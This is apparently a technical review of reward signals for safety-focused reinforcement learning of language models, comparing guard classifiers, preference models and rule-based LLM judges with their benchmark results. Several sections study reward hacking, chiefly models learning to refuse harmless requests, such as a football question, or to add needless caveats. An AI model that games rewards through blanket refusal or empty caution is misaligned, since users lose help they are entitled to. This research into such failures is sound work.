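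The experiments used REINFORCE++ to train Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models, which were prompted to reason before answering. On models that had already had safety training, the method reduced attack success by up to 95 per cent. The result supports using guard labels as a reward, but the constantly changing attacks may have contributed as much to the improvement. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that, if the game reaches equilibrium, the defender answers every request safely. The proof counts an answer as safe if the guard classifies it as safe, so the guarantee depends on the guard's accuracy.

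*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains a model that can look up safety rules with a tool, and takes most of the reward from Qwen3Guard. A safe response earns 1.5 points on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a sensitive one, and an unsafe response earns nothing for safety. On sensitive prompts, complying earns another 1.0 and over-refusal earns nothing. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the policy has invented a rule without looking it up, and the whole reward drops to 0 if it has. Each faulty lookup subtracts 0.4.

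The three projects reward the same behaviour quite differently. The table below leaves out the format and tool terms, and both of Self-RedTeam's amounts are 1.

| Prompt and response | Qwen3Guard hybrid | Self-RedTeam | Adaptive Safe Context Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refusal | −5 or lower | +2 | 1.5 |
| Harmful prompt, safe answer without refusing | WorldPM score | 0 | 1.5 |
| Harmful prompt, harmful answer | −10 or lower | −2 | 0 |
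| Harmless or sensitive prompt, safe and helpful answer | not in training | +2 | 1.5 |
| Harmless or sensitive prompt, refusal | not in training | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose a user asks how to hurt a classmate, and the model replies with advice on handling the conflict. A guard would probably label this reply safe and not a refusal in all three projects. The hybrid reward would usually score it higher than a refusal, Self-RedTeam would score it lower, and the third scheme would score the two equally. Even with an accurate guard, then, much of the reward remains to be decided. If the third scheme simply adds up its points, it also gives 1.0 to an unsafe answer that complies with a sensitive prompt, twice as much as it gives a safe refusal.

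Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 only to measure results, not to give rewards.

### The TARS recipe

The most fully documented open recipe is TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), from Kim and colleagues. It starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with no reasoning training, and has three stages.

1. Light supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write a reasoning trace. Kim and colleagues took 1,000 harmful prompts from three safety datasets, collected four responses to each from DeepSeek-R1 and dropped those with empty traces, which left about 3,600 examples. They stopped after three epochs at a low learning rate so that the model's responses stayed varied. The examples did not all have to be safe, because their purpose was to show the model how to reason.
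2. The prompt set for reinforcement learning has 2,000 prompts. The harmful ones come from WildJailbreak, from the Aegis safety dataset and from automated attacks on the model produced by the first stage. The harmless ones come from UltraFeedback, a set of ordinary instructions, and the borderline ones from OR-Bench.
3. GRPO then runs for three epochs, with eight rollouts per prompt and up to 4,096 tokens in each. A run took 5 to 10 hours on four A6000 GPUs.

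On harmful prompts, the scorer is OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment, hate and violence. It receives only the final answer. If s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on are the category scores, the safety reward is

$$r_s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_i s_i<0.1\\ 1-\max_i s_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On harmless prompts, an open preference reward model called GRM scores the answer, and a sigmoid converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, written r<sub>n</sub>. The total reward is

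$$R=r_f\times\begin{cases}r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ r_n & \text{for a harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

where r<sub>f</sub> is the format check, 1 or 0. The sigmoid keeps r<sub>n</sub> above 0, so a policy can't gain by breaking its tags.

An answer whose worst category score is 0.7 gets a reward of 0.3, and one whose worst score is 0.08 gets the full 1. Kim and colleagues added the 0.1 threshold to give the policy more freedom to explore. It also prevents GRPO's normalisation from magnifying small differences between acceptable answers. If seven answers had a worst score of 0.02 and the eighth had 0.06, all eight would be acceptable, but without the threshold the eighth would get an advantage of −2.65. With the threshold, all eight get a reward of 1, so each has an advantage of zero.

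Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three other ways of training the same small model, using the same prompts and matched compute. The first was supervised training on eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt. The second was a form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, in this case ranked by the reward. The third was reinforcement learning with the same scorers as TARS but no reasoning traces. They trained models with each method on five prompt mixes, from 10 to 90 per cent harmful, then measured how often the models resisted four kinds of attack on HarmBench and how often they answered the harmless questions in XSTest.

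TARS gave the best balance of the two measures. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than supervised training with reasoning, which suggests that the reward contributed at least as much as the reasoning traces. Changing the mix of prompts had equally little effect on the safety of the DPO and supervised models. TARS also gave a better balance than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is more than five times its size. TARS was slightly ahead of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content.

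The clearest figures come from the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In a PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewording the request. Among responses with a complete reasoning trace, TARS resisted 94.5 per cent of these attacks and the supervised model resisted 73.0 per cent. A GCG attack searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. The corresponding figures for GCG were 92.8 and 82.7 per cent, but only 69 per cent of the TARS responses closed their reasoning tag, compared with 92 per cent of the supervised ones. TARS was still safer among responses with broken tags, at 83.8 per cent compared with 78.9 per cent for the supervised model.

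This is good evidence for trained scorers, because the HarmBench classifier that measured the safety results had no part in the reward. But the supervised baseline may be weaker than necessary, because it learned from R1, whose safety DeepSeek itself called moderate. A safer teacher might have narrowed the gap.

Kim and colleagues released their data, code and models, but their recipe still depends on OpenAI's closed Moderation API. A run with an equal prompt mix sends it about 24,000 answers, and if OpenAI changed or withdrew the classifier, nobody could reproduce the rewards exactly. Developers also can't inspect it to find out why an answer scored 0.08. Any harmful answer that scores below 0.1 earns the full reward, which is a concern because Souly and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service, possibly in an older version, missed most of the harm in the responses they tested.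 An open substitute looks feasible. When Kim and colleagues used GRM on harmful prompts as well, they got a similar trade-off between safety and refusal, although changing the prompt mix then gave them a narrower range of models to choose from.

### Preference models as safety scorers

Jia and colleagues trained for 500 episodes and did all their scoring with a preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. This general reward model had the top results on the RewardBench tests. Their method is the simplest in this literature because it needs no guard classifier, written policy or labels for individual responses.

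The gains over supervised training were similarly modest on the DeepSeek-derived model and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score rose from 0.73 to 0.81 and its AIR-Bench score from 0.40 to 0.58. Supervised training on STAR-1 reached 0.78 and 0.51, and contrastive pivot optimization, which learns from pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning, reached 0.79 and 0.55. Accuracy rose from 40.6 to 44.1 per cent on the AIME25 mathematics competition but fell from 59.5 to 58.3 per cent on GPQA.

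Jia and colleagues also examined how training changed the model's reasoning. They gave each version of the DeepSeek-derived model the same text and measured its uncertainty about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a trace often changes direction. On AttaQ's harmful prompts, average uncertainty fell from 0.24 bits to 0.09 with reinforcement learning and to 0.12 with supervised training. On mathematics problems, it fell less with reinforcement learning (from 3.12 to 3.00) than with supervised training (to 2.73). They infer that the reward taught the model to settle quickly on harmful requests while still exploring in mathematics. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they come from one model and a handful of words.

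The AttaQ scores call for some caution because the benchmark's grader is also a preference reward model and may favor some of the same responses as Skywork. AIR-Bench, where GPT-4o judges whether the model refused, is more independent and shows the larger gain. Jia and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and they acknowledge that biases in the reward model could affect the result.

A preference model can also give separate scores for separate qualities. Chen and colleagues used ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which rated each trace and answer for safety (r<sub>s</sub>), utility and honesty. With r̄ for the mean of the three and F for the format check, their reward is

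$$R=F\times\begin{cases}r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ \min(r_s,\ \bar r) & \text{for a harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 0.9 for safety, 0.2 for utility and 0.7 for honesty, and a helpful answer scores 0.8 on all three. If only safety counted, the refusal would earn the higher reward. Under this rule, the refusal earns 0.6 and the helpful answer earns 0.8.

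The full method also trains on safe reference answers, so the reward alone does not explain its very low error rates. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, the average safety error was 19.6 per cent for the untrained model, 4.7 per cent for the method without reference answers, and 1.9 per cent for the full method. Most of the improvement therefore remained without the reference answers, though that version still added a rollout filter and the KL penalty on harmless prompts to plain GRPO.

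Projects can train their own scorer with few resources. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) used RoBERTa-base, a text encoder far smaller than any of the guards above, to give each answer four scores. On held-out data, the scores explained 85 per cent of the variation in the labels. The project then froze the scorer and used it in GRPO on Qwen2.5 chat models, whose style stayed close to the original. The paper suggests that GRPO's normalisation helped to prevent extreme behaviour, but this is doubtful because normalisation does not correct a scorer that ranks a bad answer above a good one. The 85 per cent figure also does not show that the scorer stays accurate during GRPO, since it was measured on answers written before any policy had trained against the scorer.

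### Borrowing a definition of harm

A project that downloads a guard also adopts its makers' view of what is harmful. Qwen3Guard's policy covers violence and self-harm, as most would, but also copyright violations and deliberate falsehoods about government actions or historical events. Other guards define harm differently. The Qwen team found that WildGuard matched the labels in the Aegis dataset well but was much too strict for a dataset of prompts labelled by OpenAI.

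The team partly addresses this with the "controversial" label. To create it, the team trained stricter and more lenient versions of the guard on one half of the data, ran them on the other half, and marked the examples on which the versions disagreed. Users can then treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The choice has a large effect on F1 scores. On Aegis prompts, the 8-billion-parameter guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's prompts, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

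A single switch between strict and loose can't express a more specific rule, such as allowing exploit code for security researchers while forbidding advice on weapons. For a trained scorer to apply such a rule, a project has to collect new labels and train on them, as DeepSeek did with its 106,000 responses.

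## The case for language-model judges that apply a written policy

With an LLM judge, developers can write a specific rule about harm in a sentence or two. The judge reads the rule alongside each answer and grades the answer against it. To change the rule, developers edit the text, and the judge applies the new version to the next batch of rollouts without being retrained.

A judge can also make finer distinctions than a safe-or-unsafe label allows. It can score a courteous refusal higher than a scolding one, or give extra credit to a refusal that suggests a lawful alternative. If the judge gives a reason with its score, developers can check whether it applied the rule they wrote.

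### From a written policy to a number

The simplest judge has no written policy. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a paper about evaluating safety rather than training for it, uses such a judge as a baseline. The judge sees the user's request and the model's response, and may output only "safe" or "unsafe". Because its instructions don't define harm, it applies whatever definition it learned in training, much as a downloaded guard model applies its makers' definition. As an alternative, the paper has a language model write a rubric for each request, based on the request and a specification of the relevant type of harm. A second pass checks and repairs the rubric.

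There are two common ways to get a numeric training score from a judge. Liu and colleagues, in *DeShortcut-Align*, ask the judge to write its score in a box, and a program extracts it. The other way is to ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) shows why this can be better. Its judge, Llama-3-70B, mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1 when asked to score a response from 0 to 1 against a rule. Using the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" gave finer scores. When a rule was irrelevant to the conversation, such as a rule on animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime, both probabilities were low, so the difference stayed near zero.

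A judge can grade a response against the whole written policy at once, or it can answer a list of narrow questions about the response, and a program then combines those answers. OpenAI's researchers found that language models were more accurate on a narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rated a response against a long policy. A list also shows which rule a response broke, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each rule.

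### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* is the best-documented early example of the list approach. OpenAI used the approach with PPO, on chat models without reasoning traces. The written policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each kind of request, it specified whether the model should refuse firmly and briefly, refuse gently (for instance, with empathy for a user who mentions self-harm), or comply.

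The reward is built in four steps.

1. The judge reads the request and the response and considers a series of propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". For each one it outputs yes or no, and the probability of "yes" becomes a feature.
2. A program combines the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable with faults of style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. The probability of each class is a further feature.
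3. Each feature φ<sub>i</sub> gets a weight w<sub>i</sub>. There are between 18 and 23 features, depending on which of the three responses the policy calls for.
4. The program adds the weighted sum to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

OpenAI fitted the weights to synthetic data. For a request that called for a firm refusal, a language model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. OpenAI then adjusted the weights to make the total reward rank the four correctly. With so few weights, this took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough. OpenAI also tried setting the weights by hand, which generally led to more over-refusal.

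The classes separate responses that a guard checking only for harm would score the same. The hand-set weights were 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for one with faults of style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for one with disallowed content. Suppose four rollouts answer the request for help stealing wallets: one refuses politely, one refuses at tedious length, one starts talking about pizza, and one gives instructions. Leaving out the helpfulness score, GRPO would assign them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With the harm-only guard, the first three would pass and each get +0.58, so training would reinforce the pizza reply as strongly as the polite refusal.

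OpenAI compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. One had only helpfulness data, one also had safety ratings from trained annotators, and one used the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team checked the results in the first two columns without knowing which model had written each response. For the last column, Meta's Llama Guard 2 scored responses to real user requests from the WildChat dataset.

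| Training signal | Responses without disallowed content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | Safe on WildChat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 85.7 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 98.8 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.2 |

The model trained with the rule-based reward was a few points less safe than the one trained on human ratings and avoided most of that model's over-refusal. OpenAI's headline figure, an F1 score combining the first two columns, is 97.1 for the rule-based reward and 91.7 for human ratings. But the model trained without safety data scores 95.8, so the WildChat results are a better guide to what the method achieved. Adding the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety ratings also cut over-refusal, by 16 per cent on a smaller model.

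The first model trained on the human ratings refused every harmless prompt in the test set, because only a third of the harmless prompts in the ratings included a refusal marked as bad. OpenAI had to add refusals to the data by hand and retrain before this comparison. Some annotators had also favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. With a language-model judge, developers can correct such a mistake in the instructions, and the correction applies to every later score.

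A changed rule still needs some labels. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to test and revise the judge's prompts, and a new rule needs a similar check. But a few hundred labels are far fewer than DeepSeek used for its trained safety scorer.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* trained reasoning models using a judge that graded answers against the same safety rules the models had learned to reason over. OpenAI hid the reasoning trace from the judge during reinforcement learning.

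### A constitution split into 167 questions

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2025) applied the list approach to GRPO with open models. Its written policy, or constitution, has three principles: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini expanded these into 167 questions under 40 headings, which the researchers lightly edited. Forty-two are true-or-false gates for serious violations. The rest take a letter grade, which a program converts to a number from 1 for an A to −1 for an F.

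If an answer fails any gate under a heading, that heading scores −1. Otherwise it takes the lowest grade among its questions. The program averages the headings within each principle and computes

$$r=\min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}}+s_{\text{honest}}+s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

A harmful answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and −0.6 for harmlessness therefore gets −0.6, whereas a plain average would give it 0.33.

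The model being trained writes a draft, reflects on it and writes a revision, and the judge scores both versions. If R<sub>1</sub> is the draft's score and R<sub>2</sub> the revision's, the total reward is R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub>, plus ten times the improvement if the revision is better, or minus the decline if it is worse. Dineen and colleagues added the bonus to encourage real self-correction, but it is large enough to reward bad drafts. When the revision is better, the total is 11R<sub>2</sub> − 9R<sub>1</sub>, so for a given revision, a worse draft earns more. A good draft and an equally good revision, both at 0.8, earn 1.6, while a harmful draft at −0.8 followed by the same revision earns 16. GRPO would then reinforce every token of the second rollout, including the harmful draft, and the safety tests would not detect this because they cover only the text after the reflection.

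Both the judge and the starting policy were Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored, a chat model its developer had modified to refuse very little. A safety-trained model often declined to grade harmful text. OpenAI had likewise chosen a grader trained only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content more precisely.

Training used 1,600 harmful prompts, with five rollouts per prompt, over 100 updates. It reduced attack success by up to 68.7 per cent compared with the starting model. It also did better on several safety benchmarks than DPO trained for the same number of steps, and accuracy on reasoning tasks stayed level or rose slightly. These results show that a small open judge can supply a usable reward. They provide little evidence of how much the method would add to a model that already refuses most harmful requests, because the starting model was uncensored and had plenty of room to improve.

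### Separate instructions for harmful and harmless requests

Liu and colleagues started with existing reasoning models: the 7- and 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillations and Qwen3-4B. Their judge, GPT-4o, reads the request, the reasoning trace and the answer. It follows one set of instructions for requests the dataset labels harmful and another for those it labels harmless. Each set has two criteria, worth half a point each.

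| Prompt and response | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| Harmful, trace analyses the risk safely, clear refusal | 1 |
| Harmful, trace explores how to do the harm, clear refusal | 0.5 |
| Harmful, no analysis in the trace, clear refusal | 0 |
| Harmless, helpful answer that notes why the request looks sensitive | 1 |
| Harmless, helpful answer without that note | 0.5 |
| Harmless, refusal | 0 |

The total reward is this score multiplied by the format score, which covers tags and coherence. On harmful prompts, the judge's instructions assign zero to a response with no analysis, so an empty trace earns no reward even if it passes the tag check.

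The instructions for harmless requests are less well designed. If a programmer asks how to kill a process, a reply that simply gives the command earns only half a point. To earn the full point, the model must also say that the question might look sensitive, so the reward encourages needless caveats. But this fault is visible in the instructions, and a developer could fix it by deleting a sentence.

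On the 7-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO with this reward blocked 99.9 per cent of harmful requests but refused 74.3 per cent of harmless ones across three over-refusal tests. Liu and colleagues' full method adds harmless prompts that reuse the sensitive words of harmful ones, and a penalty that makes the model rely less on the chat template. It blocked 97.1 per cent of harmful requests and refused 31.0 per cent of harmless ones. Without the extra harmless prompts, over-refusal rose to 70.0 per cent. The judge can penalise needless refusals only if the training set contains enough requests that should be answered.

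For comparison, Liu and colleagues report that the same model trained with TARS, which uses a classifier and a reward model, blocked only 79.0 per cent of harmful requests but refused 12.3 per cent of harmless ones. This doesn't settle which kind of scorer is better, because the two methods also use different training data and Liu and colleagues did not try their own recipe with a different scorer.

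### Guidelines for each prompt

The most ambitious open version so far is from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a paper that shares six authors with *DeShortcut-Align*. They used GRPO on DeepSeek-R1 distillations with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and on the full 671-billion-parameter R1. GPT-4o gives each response to a harmful prompt four scores:

- whether the reasoning identifies the risk;
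- whether the response is free of harmful content;
- whether the answer follows from the reasoning;
- whether the answer is useful within safe limits.

The four scores have equal weight. Sun and colleagues found that training became unstable when they weighted one of them much more heavily.

Before training, a different language model writes guidelines for each prompt, describing the risks that good reasoning should cover, the harmful details that might appear, and the safe advice that would help this particular user. A judge grading a response to a request for a deceptive banking email, for example, would already have a description of what to look for. The published instructions for grading the answer give 0.5 to a refusal that avoids the risk and 1 to a refusal that also offers useful help. Liu and colleagues' judge gives a bare refusal full marks for the answer. So two projects by largely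 the same people, using the same judge, reward partial help differently, and anyone can see the difference by reading the prompts.

The paper also compares its method with GRPO trained on a single verdict of safe or unsafe. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score was 92.8 for the full method and 78.7 for the single verdict. Much of that gap comes from one benchmark, BSA, which tests whether the reasoning recognises the danger and supplies three of the eight numbers in the average. Without BSA, the averages are 97.5 and 93.3. On WildJailbreak, the single verdict scored slightly higher, 99.2 against 98.4. The extra scores therefore mainly improved the reasoning, which the judge graded directly. The methods also differed in choice of data and a technique for protecting general reasoning, so not all of the improvement comes from the judge.

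An ablation better isolates the effect of each score. Removing the score for harmful content lowered the WildJailbreak result from 98.4 to 66.4. Removing the score for risk identification lowered it to 89.6, and removing the consistency score lowered it to 93.2.

Over-refusal remained a problem. The model refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests before training and 47.7 per cent after training without harmless prompts. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts with separate grading instructions, the rate fell to 22.3 per cent, but safety also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1.

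*RUBAS* (2026) applies a similar approach to agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. A language model writes a rubric for each task from the user's instruction, the type of risk and the available tools. For harmless tasks, the rubric usually turns off most safety criteria and mainly measures helpfulness. Full GRPO training of Qwen3-8B took about 3.5 hours on eight A800 GPUs, so scoring with rubrics doesn't have to make training slow.

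### What a judge costs

The price of a judge depends on how much text it reads and how often. Liu and colleagues trained their smaller models on 620 prompts, with four rollouts per prompt and two passes through the data, for a total of about 5,000 rollouts. Each rollout needed up to two judge calls, one to score it and one to check for garbled text. If a hosted model charges $2.50 per million input tokens, reading a rollout of the maximum 4,096 tokens costs about one cent per call, or two cents for both. A run would therefore cost at most about $100, plus a little for the instructions and the judge's output.

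That is affordable for most projects, but long lists of questions multiply the number of answers the judge must give. *QA-LIGN* scored two texts in each of 8,000 rollouts, so its 167 questions could require up to 2.7 million answers. Running an 8-billion-parameter judge locally avoided fees but still used compute.

A smaller judge is cheaper but may be much less accurate. OpenAI tested graders of four sizes on its hand-labelled propositions. The largest was right 93.6 per cent of the time. The next largest, trained with about 0.5 per cent as much compute, was right 74.8 per cent of the time, and the smallest was right 43.8 per cent of the time. These were 2024 models, and recent small models are more capable. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the trained model's average on two safety benchmarks fell only from 98.7 to 97.5, though that comparison did not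 include over-refusal.

The judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared judges' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of human annotators. Adding guidelines for each prompt reduced GPT-4o's average error from 0.158 to 0.101. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.279 to 0.201, which was still higher than GPT-4o's error without guidelines. OpenAI often had to revise the prompt for a single proposition several times before the judge was accurate enough. So developers can edit a rule in a minute, but they can't assume that the judge will apply the new wording as they intended.

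A judge can also score the same response differently each time it is run. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given their guidelines, agreed with people on 90 to 94 per cent of held-out responses, depending on which of the four scores they compared. These figures don't measure whether the judge would give the same response the same score twice. In GRPO, even a small inconsistency matters when the answers are equally good, because normalisation magnifies it. Using the judge's probability of "yes" as the score, instead of sampling a written score, removes one source of this randomness.

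A judge's random errors may partly cancel out over many groups, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement with people doesn't rule out systematic bias. If a judge consistently overrates a certain kind of answer, the model being trained can learn to produce it.

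## Why safety-only rewards produce models that refuse everything

A scorer that checks only for harm gives a refusal the maximum score on every prompt, including prompts the model should have helped with. A policy can therefore earn the maximum reward by refusing everything, and some projects have trained models that came close to doing so.

### Why refusal is the easiest way to earn the reward

A harmful prompt has many safe responses, whereas most mathematics problems have only one correct answer. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make a Molotov cocktail. An apology, a remark that cocktails are sweet and a blank response are all harmless, so all three could earn the full safety reward. None of them requires reasoning about the request, and the same apology would work just as well on other prompts.

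A careful answer is more likely than a refusal to be scored as harmful, and it earns no extra reward when it is safe. Suppose four of eight rollouts refuse and the other four carefully discuss the history and dangers of such weapons. Three of those four are harmless, but one gives too much detail and scores 0. The seven safe rollouts each get an advantage of +0.38, and the harmful one gets −2.65. The average advantage is therefore +0.38 for refusals and −0.38 for careful answers. Training moves the policy towards refusing, even though most of the careful answers were harmless.

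A safety-only reward doesn't correct over-refusal. If every training prompt is harmful, a refusal never loses reward. Adding harmless prompts doesn't help if the scorer still checks only for harm, because a refusal and a helpful reply both score 1. Once the policy refuses every prompt, all the responses in a group get the same score, so the reward provides no training signal and only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

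Refusing a harmful prompt is often right, so this form of reward hacking is hard to see during training. It shows up on harmless prompts, which the policy has not learned to distinguish from harmful ones. In the guard-only experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the trained Qwen3-4B refused 95.2 per cent of requests when it wrote a reasoning trace and 96.6 per cent when it didn't, but 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful. If those rates cover the whole test set, the model must also have refused at least 49 per cent of the 210 harmless prompts when it wrote a trace and at least 64 per cent when it didn't. Its mathematics scores did not fall, so it had learned to refuse whatever resembled a safety prompt rather than every prompt.

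### Training on harmful prompts alone

Kim and colleagues saw the same failure in early runs of TARS, their GRPO recipe. When they trained with a safety reward on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly levelled off near its maximum and responses became much shorter. In mathematics training, by contrast, better performance usually comes with longer responses.

They then asked the resulting model, "How do I shoot a goal in football?" Its short reasoning trace included the concern that instructions might help someone injure another player, and ended with a decision to decline politely. The answer promoted "positive and respectful interactions" and invited the user to ask about football techniques, although the original question was already about one. A phrase list would probably have missed this refusal because the answer contains no apology and no "I cannot".

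The collapse was more severe when the supervised data included empty reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning, the model left its trace empty and answered the football question with a one-sentence apology. Kim and colleagues conclude that the policy settles on the shortest reasoning it saw during supervised training. Their format check accepted empty traces, so it could not prevent this. GRPO's division by length may also have contributed.

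A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts reasoned at length about the football question and gave a long, structured answer. Some of the advice was wrong, including a warning that referees penalise shots aimed at the back of the net. Training on harmless prompts had made the model answer harmless questions again, but with only 1.5 billion parameters, it still had limited knowledge of football.

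### Changing the mix of prompts

TARS uses 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues varied the harmful share from 10% to 90% and split the rest evenly between ordinary and borderline prompts. As the harmful share rose, the models resisted more attacks, refused more harmless requests and wrote shorter reasoning traces.

The change is easy to see in the comparison models trained without reasoning traces. Kim and colleagues asked each one for a speech calling for the destruction of modern technology. The model trained with a 0.1 share objected, then drafted a long speech about responsible innovation. At 0.5, the model declined and offered to help with a more balanced speech. At 0.9, it wrote a brief, generic refusal. All three responses would probably pass a harm classifier, but only the first gives the user a draft.

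Adding borderline prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench reduced needless refusals while maintaining safety, compared with training on harmful and ordinary prompts only. This included the models trained on mostly harmful prompts. The refusal test, XSTest, uses different questions from OR-Bench, so the models had not simply memorised which questions to answer.

Harmless prompts also reduced over-refusal in the LLM-judge projects of Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, but GRPO can reinforce helpful answers only if the policy already produces some. Kim and colleagues tried heavier supervised training before reinforcement learning, with about three times the learning rate and twice as many epochs. The average reward of eight sampled answers on the harmless training prompts was 0.85, compared with 0.91 after lighter supervised training. Reinforcement learning from this starting point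 gave a worse balance of safety and refusal and a narrower range of models to choose from.

When trained on an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the TARS model adjusted the length of its responses to the request. On Sorry-Bench, a set of potentially unsafe requests, it averaged 290 tokens of reasoning and 165 tokens of answer for hate speech, compared with 457 and 609 for advice it might not be qualified to give. The model trained on harmful prompts alone, by contrast, reasoned little even about football.

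Kim and colleagues suggest that the model also learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts internally, before it began to reason. They projected each model's representations of attack prompts and XSTest questions onto a plane and measured the margin between the two groups. Their project page, Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS*, reports margins of 2.21 for TARS, 1.03 for supervised training and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without reasoning. This is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning without reasoning had a smaller margin than supervised training but gave a better balance.

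### Measuring hacking in vision-language models

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-Instruct models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. These are chat models that take images as well as text, not reasoning models, and their responses were at most 256 tokens. For each image and question, the model had to answer or refuse. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, had labelled every prompt harmless, harmful or ambiguous.

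All the models first had supervised training on mostly harmless prompts. GRPO then used 415 harmless and 234 harmful prompts in the "clean" setting, while the "ambiguous" setting added 260 ambiguous ones. Yao and colleagues compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward depends on the prompt's label and on whether a phrase list detects a refusal.
- The answer-aware reward halves a similar score and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference response.
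- The evidence-aware reward also gives credit for naming objects in the image and penalises words found in neither the reference response nor a list of those objects.

The table shows the points for refusing and answering.

| Prompt and response | Outcome-only | Answer-aware, before halving |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refusal | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Harmful, answer | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless, refusal | −1.5 | −1.5 |
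| Harmless, answer | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous, refusal | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Ambiguous, answer | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The outcome-only reward is less extreme than one that only penalises harm, because it also penalises refusing harmless requests. It favours refusal only on harmful or ambiguous prompts.

To measure the results, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B as a reference judge, which they call an oracle. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses that the judge classifies as hacking, mostly because they refuse needlessly or are too generic to help. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share, but only among prompts where reinforcement learning raised the training reward:

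$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big(\text{hacking}\mid r(y_{\text{RL}})>r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big)$$

Here r is the training reward, y<sub>RL</sub> is the trained model's response, and y<sub>SFT</sub> is the response of the supervised model it started from. Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacks, and the reward went up for 50 responses, 30 of which are hacks. The hacking rate is 40 per cent (40/100) and the NRFR is 60 per cent (30/50), so hacks are overrepresented among the responses whose reward went up.

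The judge also rated the responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. The results below are for the clean setting.

| Reward and measure | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, hacking rate (%) | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware, hacking rate (%) | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, hacking rate (%) | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
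| Answer-aware, responses worse than before (%) | 40.0 | 35.3 | 41.7 | 26.4 |
| Answer-aware, average change in rating | +0.21 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.22 |

With the outcome-only reward, the smallest model's reward kept rising while its average rating fell by 0.98. Larger models hacked the reward less, but even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9 per cent of responses got worse and the average rating fell by 0.64. The answer-aware reward improved the average rating at every size, though many individual responses still got worse.

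The NRFR was higher than the hacking rate for both rewards at 2 and 32 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning creates new failures, but the measure doesn't quite show that, because it doesn't account for whether the supervised model had already failed on the same prompt. The ratings from before and after training are better evidence of harm.

### What caused the damage

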